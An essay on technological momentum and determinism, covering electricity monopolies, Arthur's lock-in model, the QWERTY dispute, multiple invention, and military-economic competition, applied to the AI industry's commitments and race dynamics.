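When Samuel Insull took over the Chicago Edison Company in 1892, the city had twenty competing electricity firms. By 1907 he had consolidated them into a near-monopoly. Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* traces this to two technologies. Alternating current could travel long distances, so one station could serve a wide area, and larger steam turbines produced cheaper power. Tripling the circumference of a steam pipe, for example, lets nine times as much steam through. Insull's company bought a 5-megawatt turbine in 1905 and a 208-megawatt one in 1929, and by 1965 American utilities were buying units of 1,000 megawatts. The household price of a kilowatt-hour fell from about 544 cents in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 money.

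Falling prices made the industry grow, but Hirsh and Sovacool attribute its resistance to change to the groups that came to depend on it. Banks profited from lending to utilities, and equipment makers from supplying them. MIT and Cornell created degrees in electrical engineering to train their managers. Insull even argued for government regulation, as early as 1898, because a regulated monopoly could borrow more cheaply and faced less risk of a city takeover. State regulators had few resources and enjoyed their association with a popular industry, so they rarely opposed it.

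Hughes thought that even a system like this could change course, through "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion". In the 1960s the most efficient American turbines proved unreliable, and the largest ones suffered distorted blades and furnace faults, so building bigger no longer made power cheaper. The 1973 energy crisis raised fuel prices, and utilities had to ask for higher rates, which lost them their customers' goodwill. In 1978 Congress passed an energy law with an obscure section that encouraged small plants outside the utilities' control, such as factories that generated electricity and used the leftover steam. These plants proved competitive, and in the 1980s influential regulators and legislators began to favour more competition.

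Americans' electricity consumption kept growing after 1973, but at about 2.4 per cent a year instead of 7 per cent. The system changed in who generated the power and in the size of the plants. Nobody had planned this, since Congress did not foresee what its law would do.

A technology is much easier to resist before commitments to it exist. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage, Hughes describes how the British kept out large regional power systems for many years to protect their local governments. They did not need an energy crisis or failing turbines to do it.

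### Collingridge's dilemma

The British knew what they were protecting, but more often the people who could redirect a technology early on have little idea what it will do. Collingridge (1980) called this the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology*. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). Once the need is obvious, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming".

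In 1908 it would have been easy to change how Americans built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the 1950s chemists had traced the smog in Los Angeles to exhaust fumes, but millions of people had already bought houses they could reach only by car. Changing course is hard partly because roads and suburbs are expensive to rebuild, and partly because of politics. *Social Control of Technological Risks* emphasizes the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

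*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that the dilemma is not a true one. One reason to agree is that how much people know about a technology and how hard it is to change are both matters of degree, so there may be a period when people know enough to act and can still do so. Even late control sometimes works. In 1970 Congress ordered deep cuts in exhaust emissions, and carmakers responded by fitting catalytic converters. Changing the suburbs would have been too expensive decades earlier, but carmakers could still change a component of the car.

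Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies that they could correct after discovering a mistake, rather than rely on better forecasting. If demand falls, a utility that is building ten small power stations one after another can stop at four, but a utility that ordered one giant station can't build only part of it.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

A few powerful people, above all Insull, worked to build up the electricity system, but the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that a technology can become entrenched even if nobody is trying to entrench it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes a model in which users arrive one at a time and each permanently chooses technology A or technology B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that they become more useful as more people adopt them. For example, makers learn from experience,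 and *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, points out that a railway gains more from a track gauge if more of the connecting railways use it.

Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. With some invented numbers, the benefits might be:

| | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| User who prefers A | 10 + 0.5 × adopters of A | 8 + 0.5 × adopters of B |
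| User who prefers B | 8 + 0.5 × adopters of A | 10 + 0.5 × adopters of B |

At first everybody follows their own preference. But suppose B's supporters happen to arrive early, so that B has eight adopters and A has three. The next user prefers A, but A would now give her 11.5 and B would give her 12, so she chooses B. Once B leads by more than four adopters, both kinds of user choose it, so its lead grows with every arrival and A never recovers. A would have won in the same way if its supporters had arrived early.

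Arthur calls this lock-in. The outcome is path-dependent, meaning it depends on early and sometimes trivial events as well as on which option is better. With these numbers, each technology has an even chance of winning, and the market tips after 25 users on average. Giving A a single adopter before the process begins raises its chance from 50 to 60 per cent. Once B is a hundred adopters ahead, even a user who prefers A would need a subsidy of more than 48 points to choose it.

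Either A or B can win even though the technologies, the users' preferences and the laws of nature are identical in both histories, an outcome that strict determinism rules out. Early choices therefore matter more under path dependence than in a market where their effects fade. Arthur finds that the effects of early choices do fade when technologies become less attractive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out. The two technologies then end up with about half the market each, whatever order the users arrive in.

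But an outcome can depend on early events without anyone having chosen it. In another of Arthur's examples, drivers on an island settle on one side of the road, perhaps because a dog ran into traffic. The early users in his model have a lot of influence without knowing it. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the process towards it at the start, when a small push is enough. He also admitted that it is hard to know in advance which technology will turn out best, which is Collingridge's problem again.

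The technology that wins can also be worse for everyone. Suppose all users are alike, and technology A is worth 10 to each new user plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter, while B is worth 8 plus 0.5 for every earlier adopter. The first user chooses A because 10 is more than 8, and so does everyone after. After a hundred adopters, A is worth 20 to the next user, but B would have been worth 58 if the same hundred people had chosen it.

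This possibility depends on assumptions that often fail. In Arthur's model, users cannot wait to see what others do, and nobody owns either technology. In reality, the owner of B might sell it at a loss until it caught up. Arthur also noted that both technologies may survive if the improvements eventually run out. However, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) found that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

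### The dispute over QWERTY

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the usual example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, spent years rearranging the keys of his machine because the metal arms that carried the letters kept jamming. The gun manufacturer Remington took over production in 1873, but sales were poor, and the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival designs had no arms to jam. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had a row with the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

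By the mid-1890s the industry was nevertheless moving to QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which developed on Remington's QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. Typists wanted to learn the layout they would find in offices, and offices wanted machines that typists already knew how to use. Manufacturers switched to QWERTY because they could change layouts cheaply and trained typists could not.

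David called QWERTY "the wrong system". He based this mainly on a layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s and that holders of speed records favoured. The US Navy had supposedly found in the 1940s that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes how they tracked down the Navy report at Dvorak International.

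According to the report, fourteen typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard became 75 per cent faster, while eighteen who had extra training on QWERTY became only 28 per cent faster. But the experimenters compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which hid some of the QWERTY typists' improvement. Dvorak himself was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later researcher, Earle Strong, reported that Dvorak had run this one.

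Strong did his own study in the 1950s for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government. Training four hours a day on Dvorak, ten typists needed more than 25 days to get back to their old speed. They then improved more slowly than a matched group who kept practising on QWERTY.

Liebowitz and Margolis were right that David relied on bad evidence, and their criticism discredits the claim that Dvorak is vastly better. The typing-speed studies they cite put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent. But the typists in Strong's test had all learned QWERTY first, so it is weak evidence about which layout a beginner should learn. The test shows that retraining them was not worthwhile, and the theory of lock-in predicts such high switching costs.

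Their evidence about the early competition also partly weakens their case. Typing contests were common, and in 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. This shows that QWERTY faced serious competitors, but if people could type that fast on another keyboard, it is hard to argue that QWERTY won because it was faster.

Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Kay found that the layout was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have reached in 1873, and also that its later success was path-dependent. On this account, people kept QWERTY after the jamming problem disappeared because they had already learned it. This is good evidence that early events can settle the form of a technology for more than a century,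 but poor evidence that they do much harm, since typists seem to have lost at most a few per cent of their speed.

### The commitments around AI

Technology and Society criticizes nearly every influential American who talks about AI for describing it as an independent force. The mistake is understandable, because commitments are building up around AI much as they did around electricity. Companies keep buying chips to run it, and when sales grow fast, much of the stock is new. If the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubled every nine months, about half of all the AI computing power ever sold would be less than nine months old. If sales then leveled off, the total would still double in about a year, ignoring retired chips.

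AI companies have also signed contracts for computing power years in advance, counting on future customers to cover the bill. These contracts give the companies, their suppliers and their lenders a strong interest in AI being used as widely as possible.

A company may commit itself like this to save money. Short contracts fit Collingridge's advice because they are easier to get out of, but suppliers often charge more for them. A company that signs them may therefore pay more than a competitor with long ones.

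AI research has become tied to one kind of hardware, much as typing became tied to the QWERTY keyboard. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained an image-recognition program called AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games, and it beat its competitors by a wide margin. Graphics chips are good at doing many simple calculations at once. Researchers came to favour designs that suited these chips, chipmakers improved the chips for those designs, and programmers wrote software for both. An approach that needed very different hardware would now have to compete with more than a decade of this work. Nobody knows whether such an approach would be better, because the alternatives haven't been tried on the same scale.

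Organizations can also come to depend on AI itself. A business may need only a few weeks of testing to replace one model with another, but going back to working without AI is harder if it has stopped hiring and training people to do the work. The same is true of a tax office or a hospital, so these organizations can all remain dependent on the AI industry even though each can change suppliers.

### What could be undone

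Some long contracts for computing power may be among the easiest commitments to reverse, even though they sound the most solid. If the data centre hasn't been built, the buyer and supplier can renegotiate. One of them will lose money, perhaps enough to go bankrupt, but a cancellation fee only moves money from one company to another. Society loses the work already done and whatever the data centre would have been worth. Governments can also intervene at this stage, for example by refusing planning permission or a grid connection.

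Chips already running are harder to give up because their owners want to earn back what they paid. But chips do not last as long as power stations or railways. Companies typically write them off over about five or six years, so the industry has to keep buying new ones. A government that wanted to slow AI down could restrict new purchases and wait, without shutting anything off.

Dependence on AI is easier to limit in advance than to reverse, and no single organization can reverse it for everyone. A hospital, for example, can keep enough trained staff to work without AI for a month and check every year that they still can. A government could require this of essential services, though they would lose some of the savings that made AI attractive.

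Knowledge is the hardest thing to take back. Once researchers have published a method, or a company has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can reliably recall every copy. Governments can still control large-scale use because it needs a lot of hardware, but it is probably too late to choose a world without AI of roughly today's kind.

### Whether a crash would break the momentum

If investors lost confidence in AI, orders for new chips would fall first, and growth in computing power would slow within months. Most existing data centres would probably keep running, because someone who buys a bankrupt company's chips cheaply can make a profit as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity, staff and repairs. Something similar happened in the telecommunications crash at the start of this century, when Global Crossing, which had laid fibre-optic cables under the oceans,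 filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 and its network went on carrying traffic under new owners. Chips age much faster than cables, however, so a five-year slump would do more lasting damage to AI than the telecommunications crash did to the internet.

AI has been through slumps before. Governments cut research funding in the 1970s, and the market for specialized AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s. Both slumps probably delayed AI but didn't end it, even though few businesses relied on it then. A crash now would hit an industry with many more paying customers. It might postpone more capable systems by years and might push developers towards smaller, cheaper models, but it would be very unlikely to make people stop using the systems they already have.

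A crash would not put anyone in control either. Creditors would keep the projects that made money, and a company short of cash might cut its safety research before its products. The electricity case suggests that a crash could still be politically useful. Utilities had controlled their regulators for decades, and they lost much of that power only when their costs rose and their customers turned against them. Congress took advantage of this in 1978, largely by accident. Legislators who wanted to use an AI slump on purpose would have to decide beforehand what to change, because the companies would regain their influence as soon as investment recovered.

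## Whether inventions come in a fixed order

Momentum and lock-in explain why people find it hard to give up a technology they depend on. Many determinists also think societies had little choice about inventing it. They argue that each invention becomes possible once earlier ones exist, and that somebody then makes it fairly soon, so inventors are discovering a sequence that was already there.

Inventions do come in a partly fixed order, since nobody could have built a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. In Asterisk's *the universal tech tree*, Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes his diagram of over 1,550 technologies, which links each one to those it drew on. The term "tech tree" comes from games, above all Sid Meier's *Civilization* (1991), in which players must acquire one technology to unlock the next.

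But prerequisites leave much of the order open. If one chain of three inventions leads to the telescope and a separate chain of three leads to the power loom, people can make the six inventions in twenty orders without skipping a prerequisite. The order has also differed between regions. In the Near East, people farmed for some two thousand years before they made pottery, while in Japan they made pottery more than ten thousand years before they farmed rice.

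Such a diagram also records only the routes inventors happened to take. Gunsmiths were making revolving firearms in the 1500s, and in the 1870s an astronomer adapted the mechanism to take photographs in quick succession, which helped lead to the film camera. Someone who had never seen a revolver might well have found another way to move a photographic plate.

### Multiple discovery

The best evidence for a fixed sequence is that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found that they could make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it, the method smelters still use. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on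 the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer gave the patent office notice of an almost identical design the same day. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) uses all three cases to argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible.

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list in 1922 of 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. It includes calculus, natural selection and sunspots, which four people discovered in 1611. Robert Merton later counted 261 cases. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) also pointed out that the idea of multiple discovery was itself an example, because people had been noticing the pattern independently for centuries.

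Some discoveries on the 1922 list were far from simultaneous. Ogburn and Thomas credit the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years later. They also include Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity, which three botanists rediscovered in 1900. Such cases are good evidence that someone else would eventually have made the discovery, but also evidence against a fixed date for it.

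A more basic problem is that a list of multiple discoveries leaves out everything that only one person discovered. The economist Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show that independent discovery is possible, not how common it is. A longer list has the same problem. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a dataset of 10,927 pairs of near-simultaneous scientific papers, but the pairs alone don't show how many papers had no match.

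In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of industry, took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had worked on each. He found more than one plausible effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. The proportions did not vary much between decades or fields.

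The 72 successes (38 per cent of the total) are a more useful figure than the 105 efforts, because the efforts include cases such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent on a kind of transistor, which he almost certainly could not have built with the materials of the time. Both figures are well below Lemley's. *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* reports, from surveys of major technologies, that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time.

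The rates are even lower for less famous work. Potter cites Clancy's tentative estimates that 2 to 3 per cent of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has about an 8 per cent chance of being reinvented within ten years. Potter suspects that important problems attract more people. If so, independent invention depends heavily on how many people want the result.

There is also a bias in the other direction. As Ogburn noted, people have no reason to reinvent something once it is widely known. Thomas Hancock worked out how to vulcanize rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's, so Potter did not count him as an independent inventor. Nobody can tell whether Hancock would have worked it out a few years later without the sample.

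### Removing one inventor

A simple model can connect these counts with inevitability. Suppose many people are working on a problem, each has a small chance of solving it in a given decade, and one person's success doesn't affect anyone else's. The number who solve it then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If an average of *m* people would solve it in a decade, the chance that nobody does is e⁻ᵐ, where e is about 2.718.

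| Average number of discoverers | Nobody | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 4% |

If one of the people who made a discovery had never been born, everyone else would have been as likely to succeed as before. With an average of three discoverers per decade, there would still be a 95 per cent chance that somebody made the discovery in the same decade. With an average of one, the chance would be 63 per cent, rising to 86 per cent over two decades. Removing an inventor would therefore usually delay a discovery without preventing it.

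Removing most of the people working on a problem, however, can delay a discovery. If a funding agency decides that ten teams are wasteful and pays for only one, the average number of teams that succeed within a decade might fall from 3 to 0.3, and the discovery probably won't happen that decade. Merton warned in 1963 that with too few researchers, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable" for some time. He thought that discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified because historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many people tried.

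In the same model, Potter's finding of two or more successful inventors in 38 per cent of cases implies an average of about 0.9 successful inventors per invention, if every invention has the same average. At that average, nobody would make about two in five possible inventions. This estimate is very rough, since averages differ and famous inventions discourage repeats. Still, data that look like strong support for inevitability are compatible with people missing many possible inventions, at least for a while.

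The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), who thinks that technology converges much as biological evolution does, cites 1,546 parallel discoveries that the psychologist Dean Simonton assembled. More data of this kind would not settle how many possible discoveries nobody makes, because those leave no record. Different models can produce the same mix of double, triple and quadruple discoveries but imply different numbers of missed ones.

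The model also assumes independence, which can make a discovery look more certain than it is. Suppose the average is three, but there is a one in five chance that a war closes every laboratory. The chance that nobody makes the discovery then rises from 5 per cent to 24 per cent, because the war would stop everyone at once.

It also assumes that no single person matters much. If one scientist has a 90 per cent chance of success and everyone else together would average only 0.1 discoverers, losing that scientist leaves a 90 per cent chance that nobody succeeds. Merton thought that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. On this view, geniuses are replaceable in the long run, but losing one could delay many discoveries at once. Accidental discoveries may be harder to replace. Lemley notes that when only one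 person made an invention, it was often because of an accident or a mistake in an experiment, and there is no reason to expect ten rivals to be close to having the same accident.

Finally, the model assumes the goal is fixed. Charles Parsons and Gustaf de Laval both built steam turbines in the 1880s, but their designs differed. Counting them as inventors of the same thing is reasonable when asking whether steam turbines would have existed without Parsons, but not when asking which kind power stations would have used.

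### The Americas and Eurasia

Clancy asks whether people would invent the same things if history ran again. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had asked a similar question about evolution. The history of the Americas is the closest thing to a second run, because people there had almost no contact with Eurasia for more than ten thousand years. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated fields, cities with street grids, currency, tax officials and a number system with a zero. Barnett and colleagues infer from such similarities that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

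These striking similarities amount to fewer independent cases than they seem to. The Spanish, for example, got zero from India through the Arab world. Peoples within Eurasia constantly borrowed from each other, as did peoples within Mesoamerica, so comparing the two regions provides close to two observations, however many societies are included.

There were also large differences. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron or made gunpowder before Europeans arrived. Mesoamericans put wheels on small figurines but did not build carts. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology*, a textbook, points out that they had no horses or oxen to pull them. A determinist can easily accept the wheel example, since Mesoamericans knew of the wheel and only its use depended on the local animals.

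Inca record-keeping is a stronger counterexample to a fixed order. The Incas faced much the same administrative problems in running their empire as the Egyptians and Chinese, but they kept records with khipu, bundles of knotted cords. According to Sapiens, an anthropology magazine, no civilization in South America invented graphical writing in more than ten thousand years.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected similar cases and defends their relevance in *No True Scotland*. Cahokia, near what is now St. Louis, became a large and powerful hierarchical society without writing, and Pacific islanders made charts out of sticks to help them memorize how to navigate. People often dismiss such examples by saying that the societies were not "real" technological civilizations. Maas replies that this argument easily becomes circular, because if a society must have cities, writing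 and monuments to count as a civilization, then all civilizations will have them.

A better objection comes from Heilbroner, who argues that determinism applies specifically to the age of capitalism. If he is right, older societies are poor evidence for or against it. Maas answers that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so nobody can say which earlier technological choices mattered for it.

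Older societies are useful evidence because they show that more routes were workable than a modern observer would guess. But they are weak evidence of whether companies would diverge today. The Incas and the Egyptians couldn't copy each other, while engineers at different companies now read the same papers and buy from the same suppliers.

### Inventions that came late

If inventions come as soon as they can, few should have been possible centuries earlier. Potter has also tested this, using the AI model Claude to examine a wide range of inventions. He found that most could not have come much earlier than they did, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). This is stronger evidence that inventions arrive at fixed times than any list of simultaneous discoveries.

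The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* argues that a delay needs explaining only if the invention was already technically possible and had a market. Late inventions often look simple afterwards, so it is easy to assume they could have come sooner. An earlier Roots of Progress discussion adds that showing this requires checking every part, material and manufacturing process, since one missing detail could have made the invention impractical.

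The randomized clinical trial, one of Marginal Revolution's exceptions, passes that check. In a book published in 1648, the physician Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed dividing patients into two groups by lot, treating the groups differently and comparing the number of funerals. Seventeenth-century doctors were able to draw lots, but researchers didn't publish the first well-known randomized trial of a drug, streptomycin for tuberculosis, until 1948.

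Determinists could reply that there was no market for randomized trials because doctors did not want anyone testing their treatments. That may be true, but if every long delay counts as proof that nobody wanted the invention, no delay could count against determinism. Determinists who make this reply also concede that the date depended on what doctors wanted, and a different medical profession might have wanted something else.

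Potter could examine only things that people eventually invented, so his list unavoidably omits anything that has been possible since 1648 but that everyone is still overlooking.

### Whether small events matter

Ilija Lichkovski, replying to Barnett and colleagues, argues that a few events and people have far more influence than the rest, so small differences at the right moment can change the course of history. His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Lichkovski thinks following protocol would probably have led to a nuclear war that ended advanced civilization.

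Petrov's decision to report the missile warning as a false alarm is a fair answer to anyone who says that humanity will develop the same technologies whatever people choose, even if his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But his decision affected whether people would go on inventing at all, rather than which technology they would invent next. Inventions could still come in a fixed order for as long as people kept making them.

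Lichkovski also thinks that small differences multiply, so that histories diverge more and more over many inventions. Some differences do multiply, as in Arthur's model of lock-in, but many others disappear. If Bell had been too ill to finish his telephone in 1876, the world would probably still have had Gray's. Small events matter most where nobody else could take over, and multiple discovery is evidence that important inventions often have more than one potential inventor.

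Another of Lichkovski's examples fits determinism better than he suggests. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it had much less effect there, because Chinese has thousands of characters and European alphabets have a few dozen letters. Although the invention's effects differed by place, the reason Lichkovski gives is a practical constraint on printing that no individual could easily have changed.

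### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a much more cautious version of the idea that technology has a fixed destination. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless people effectively stop trying to develop science and technology, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He means capabilities such as flight, not particular devices such as the Boeing 747. He does not say when this will happen, and different histories could reach the same capabilities in a different order.

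The condition might not hold, because a nuclear war or a permanent decline could end all research. But the conjecture could also fail while research as a whole continues, because interest in a particular capability might fade. Suppose an average of one person would make a discovery in the first decade, and this average halves every decade afterwards as researchers move to other subjects. The averages for all future decades add up to two, which leaves a 14 per cent chance that nobody ever makes the discovery. If the average stayed at one per decade, that chance would shrink towards zero.

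Bostrom could reply that important capabilities keep attracting interest because they are important. This is usually right, but it is a prediction about what people will want and what societies will allow, including whether bans can last. The laws of physics determine which technologies are possible, but the conjecture holds only if people keep trying to build them.

### One discovery or several in AI

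Leading AI companies now often reach similar results within months of each other. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. People could solve all the environments, while the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent.

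This resembles the case of Hall and Héroult, but the two companies are much less independent than those inventors were. Both build on the transformer, a design for neural networks that Google researchers published in 2017. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers still move between the leading companies. Most of the industry's advanced chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Both companies also knew about the same test and could aim to do well on it.

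The two scores are therefore more like one discovery that two companies completed than two separate discoveries, so they are weak evidence that AI would have taken the same form if, for instance, researchers in 2012 had lacked graphics chips. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this kind of luck the "hardware lottery", though Maas doubts that it fixed the field's direction permanently.

The evidence about dates is a little stronger. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later. But this is a single case, and the computing power available in 2020 depended on how much chipmakers and their customers had chosen to spend.

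Shared knowledge makes it harder for one company to prevent a result by stopping. If Anthropic had closed in the summer of 2026, OpenAI would have kept all its staff, chips and methods. But AI companies also share suppliers, so a long interruption at TSMC would hold back nearly all of them at once.

How long rivals take to catch up with a leading company gives some idea of how replaceable that company is. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it took about a year for a rival, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, to match it. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model with freely downloadable weights.

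The research group Epoch AI has estimated these gaps more systematically. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The open-weight gap was probably shorter partly because Meta, an American company, released some of the best open models in the earlier years.

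Such estimates could be too low because they compare released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. Developers who are behind can also prepare their models for well-known tests, which may make the models look closer to the frontier than they are in ordinary use.

If the leaders stopped, a Chinese company could take much longer than seven months to reach their next result. Followers are fast partly because they learn from the leader that a thing can be done, get hints about how, and can train their own models on the leader's outputs. Without a leader, they would have to find the next step themselves. If only one of several companies at the frontier stopped, though, the delay might be only weeks, because the others would already be working on the same problem.

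## Competition as the force behind technological change

AI companies could all stop working on a problem, but each has to worry that a rival will continue. Allan Dafoe thinks this kind of pressure explains why technology seems to follow its own course over the centuries. In his theory, military-economic adaptationism, economic and military competition selects which technologies and social forms survive. Groups may reject a powerful technology, but they then lose ground to groups that adopt it.

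Historians who oppose determinism often say that a new technology opens a door but doesn't make anyone walk through it. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, by then directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, agreed that technology opens the door, but said "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

### How competition selects

Groups at first treat a new technology differently because of their religion, laws or tastes. One group then uses it in a way that brings in more money, food or soldiers. The others can copy that group or gradually lose customers, territory or people to it. Eventually most of the surviving groups use the technology, even if none of them wanted a world in which everyone did.

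A small but lasting advantage is enough for competition to favour a technology. If a technology adds one percentage point to a country's yearly growth, after a century that country's economy will be about 2.7 times as large as that of an otherwise equal neighbour that refused the technology. After twenty years, though, it will be only about 22 per cent larger, so the neighbour has a long time to reverse its decision.

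Competition can push countries to adopt technology even in peacetime, because governments imagine future wars and prepare for them. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a plane to crash. But this anticipation also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any decision to adopt a technology could be a response to an imagined rival. Governments can also misjudge their rivals. In 1960 many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it had only a handful.

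Research on how countries adopt technology supports the theory. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue from a systematic study that countries adopt technology faster when competition between states is stronger, because their leaders do not want to be vulnerable to attack or coercion. Since most countries get most of their technology from abroad, this is evidence about how quickly they take up existing inventions, and much weaker evidence about whether competition determines what people invent.

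Competition forces rivals to adopt new technology only when they can take something important from each other and no higher authority protects those that fall behind. The Amish refuse many modern technologies, yet their numbers in the United States keep growing, partly because American law stops their better-equipped neighbours from seizing their farms.

The advantage must also be large and arrive before others can catch up, which is doubtful for AI. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect military strength broadly but only after a delay. Lawfare adds that rivals quickly copy advances in AI, so a country that races ahead may speed up its competitors. But if AI systems began rapidly improving their successors, a lead of a few months might become decisive. People who disagree about whether competition makes AI unstoppable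 often disagree about whether a lead would be decisive.

The theory can also become circular. If "advantageous" just means "whatever survived", then advantageous technologies survive by definition. To avoid this, Dafoe needs cases where the advantage was obvious beforehand, such as a ship that could sail against the wind.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe's main example is Japan. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, preferred a society with sword-bearing samurai at the top. According to Dafoe, they gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demanded that Japan open to trade, and said he would return in a year with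 more ships. By 1868 reformers had overthrown the shogun, and Japan began learning all it could from the West. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese had a real choice, but only until a stronger power decided to end it.

Historians of Japan doubt the first half of this story. It owes much of its popularity to *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an American professor of English. The shoguns restricted gunmaking but never got rid of guns. Regional lords kept arsenals, and samurai studied gunnery. The historian David Howell has described how farmers used large numbers of guns to drive off boar and deer. Japanese guns changed little mainly because Japan had no major war between 1638 and the 1860s, and so had little reason to improve them.

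Although the corrected story is a weaker example of a society renouncing a weapon, it illustrates Dafoe's conditions better. The shogun had authority over the regional lords, so they had little to gain from an arms race with each other, but nobody had similar authority over Japan and the United States. Some Japanese leaders saw the danger before Perry came. They knew that Britain had defeated China in 1842, and by 1850 the Saga domain had built a furnace for casting iron cannon.

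A single case can't show how often competition has this effect, and Dafoe admits he looked for an unusually clean one. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. Even so, Japan held out for more than two centuries, which suggests it had some choice. Perry's ships also didn't determine how Japan would respond. Siam faced similar pressure from Britain and France and modernized under its existing monarchy, keeping its independence but losing territory.

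Wiblin also asked whether any of this applies to a country like Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but said a warning about falling behind an adversary can still push a government to reform. That is weaker pressure than Perry's cannon, since a government can check whether the warning is true.

### Two games between AI developers

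Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to race or to hold back until their systems are safer. The table shows one developer's payoffs, in arbitrary units, in two games.

| Developer's choice | Prisoner's dilemma, rival holds back | Prisoner's dilemma, rival races | Trust game, rival holds back | Trust game, rival races |
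|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if its rival races, it gets 1 instead of 0. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Warning them about this result wouldn't change it, because neither has misunderstood anything.

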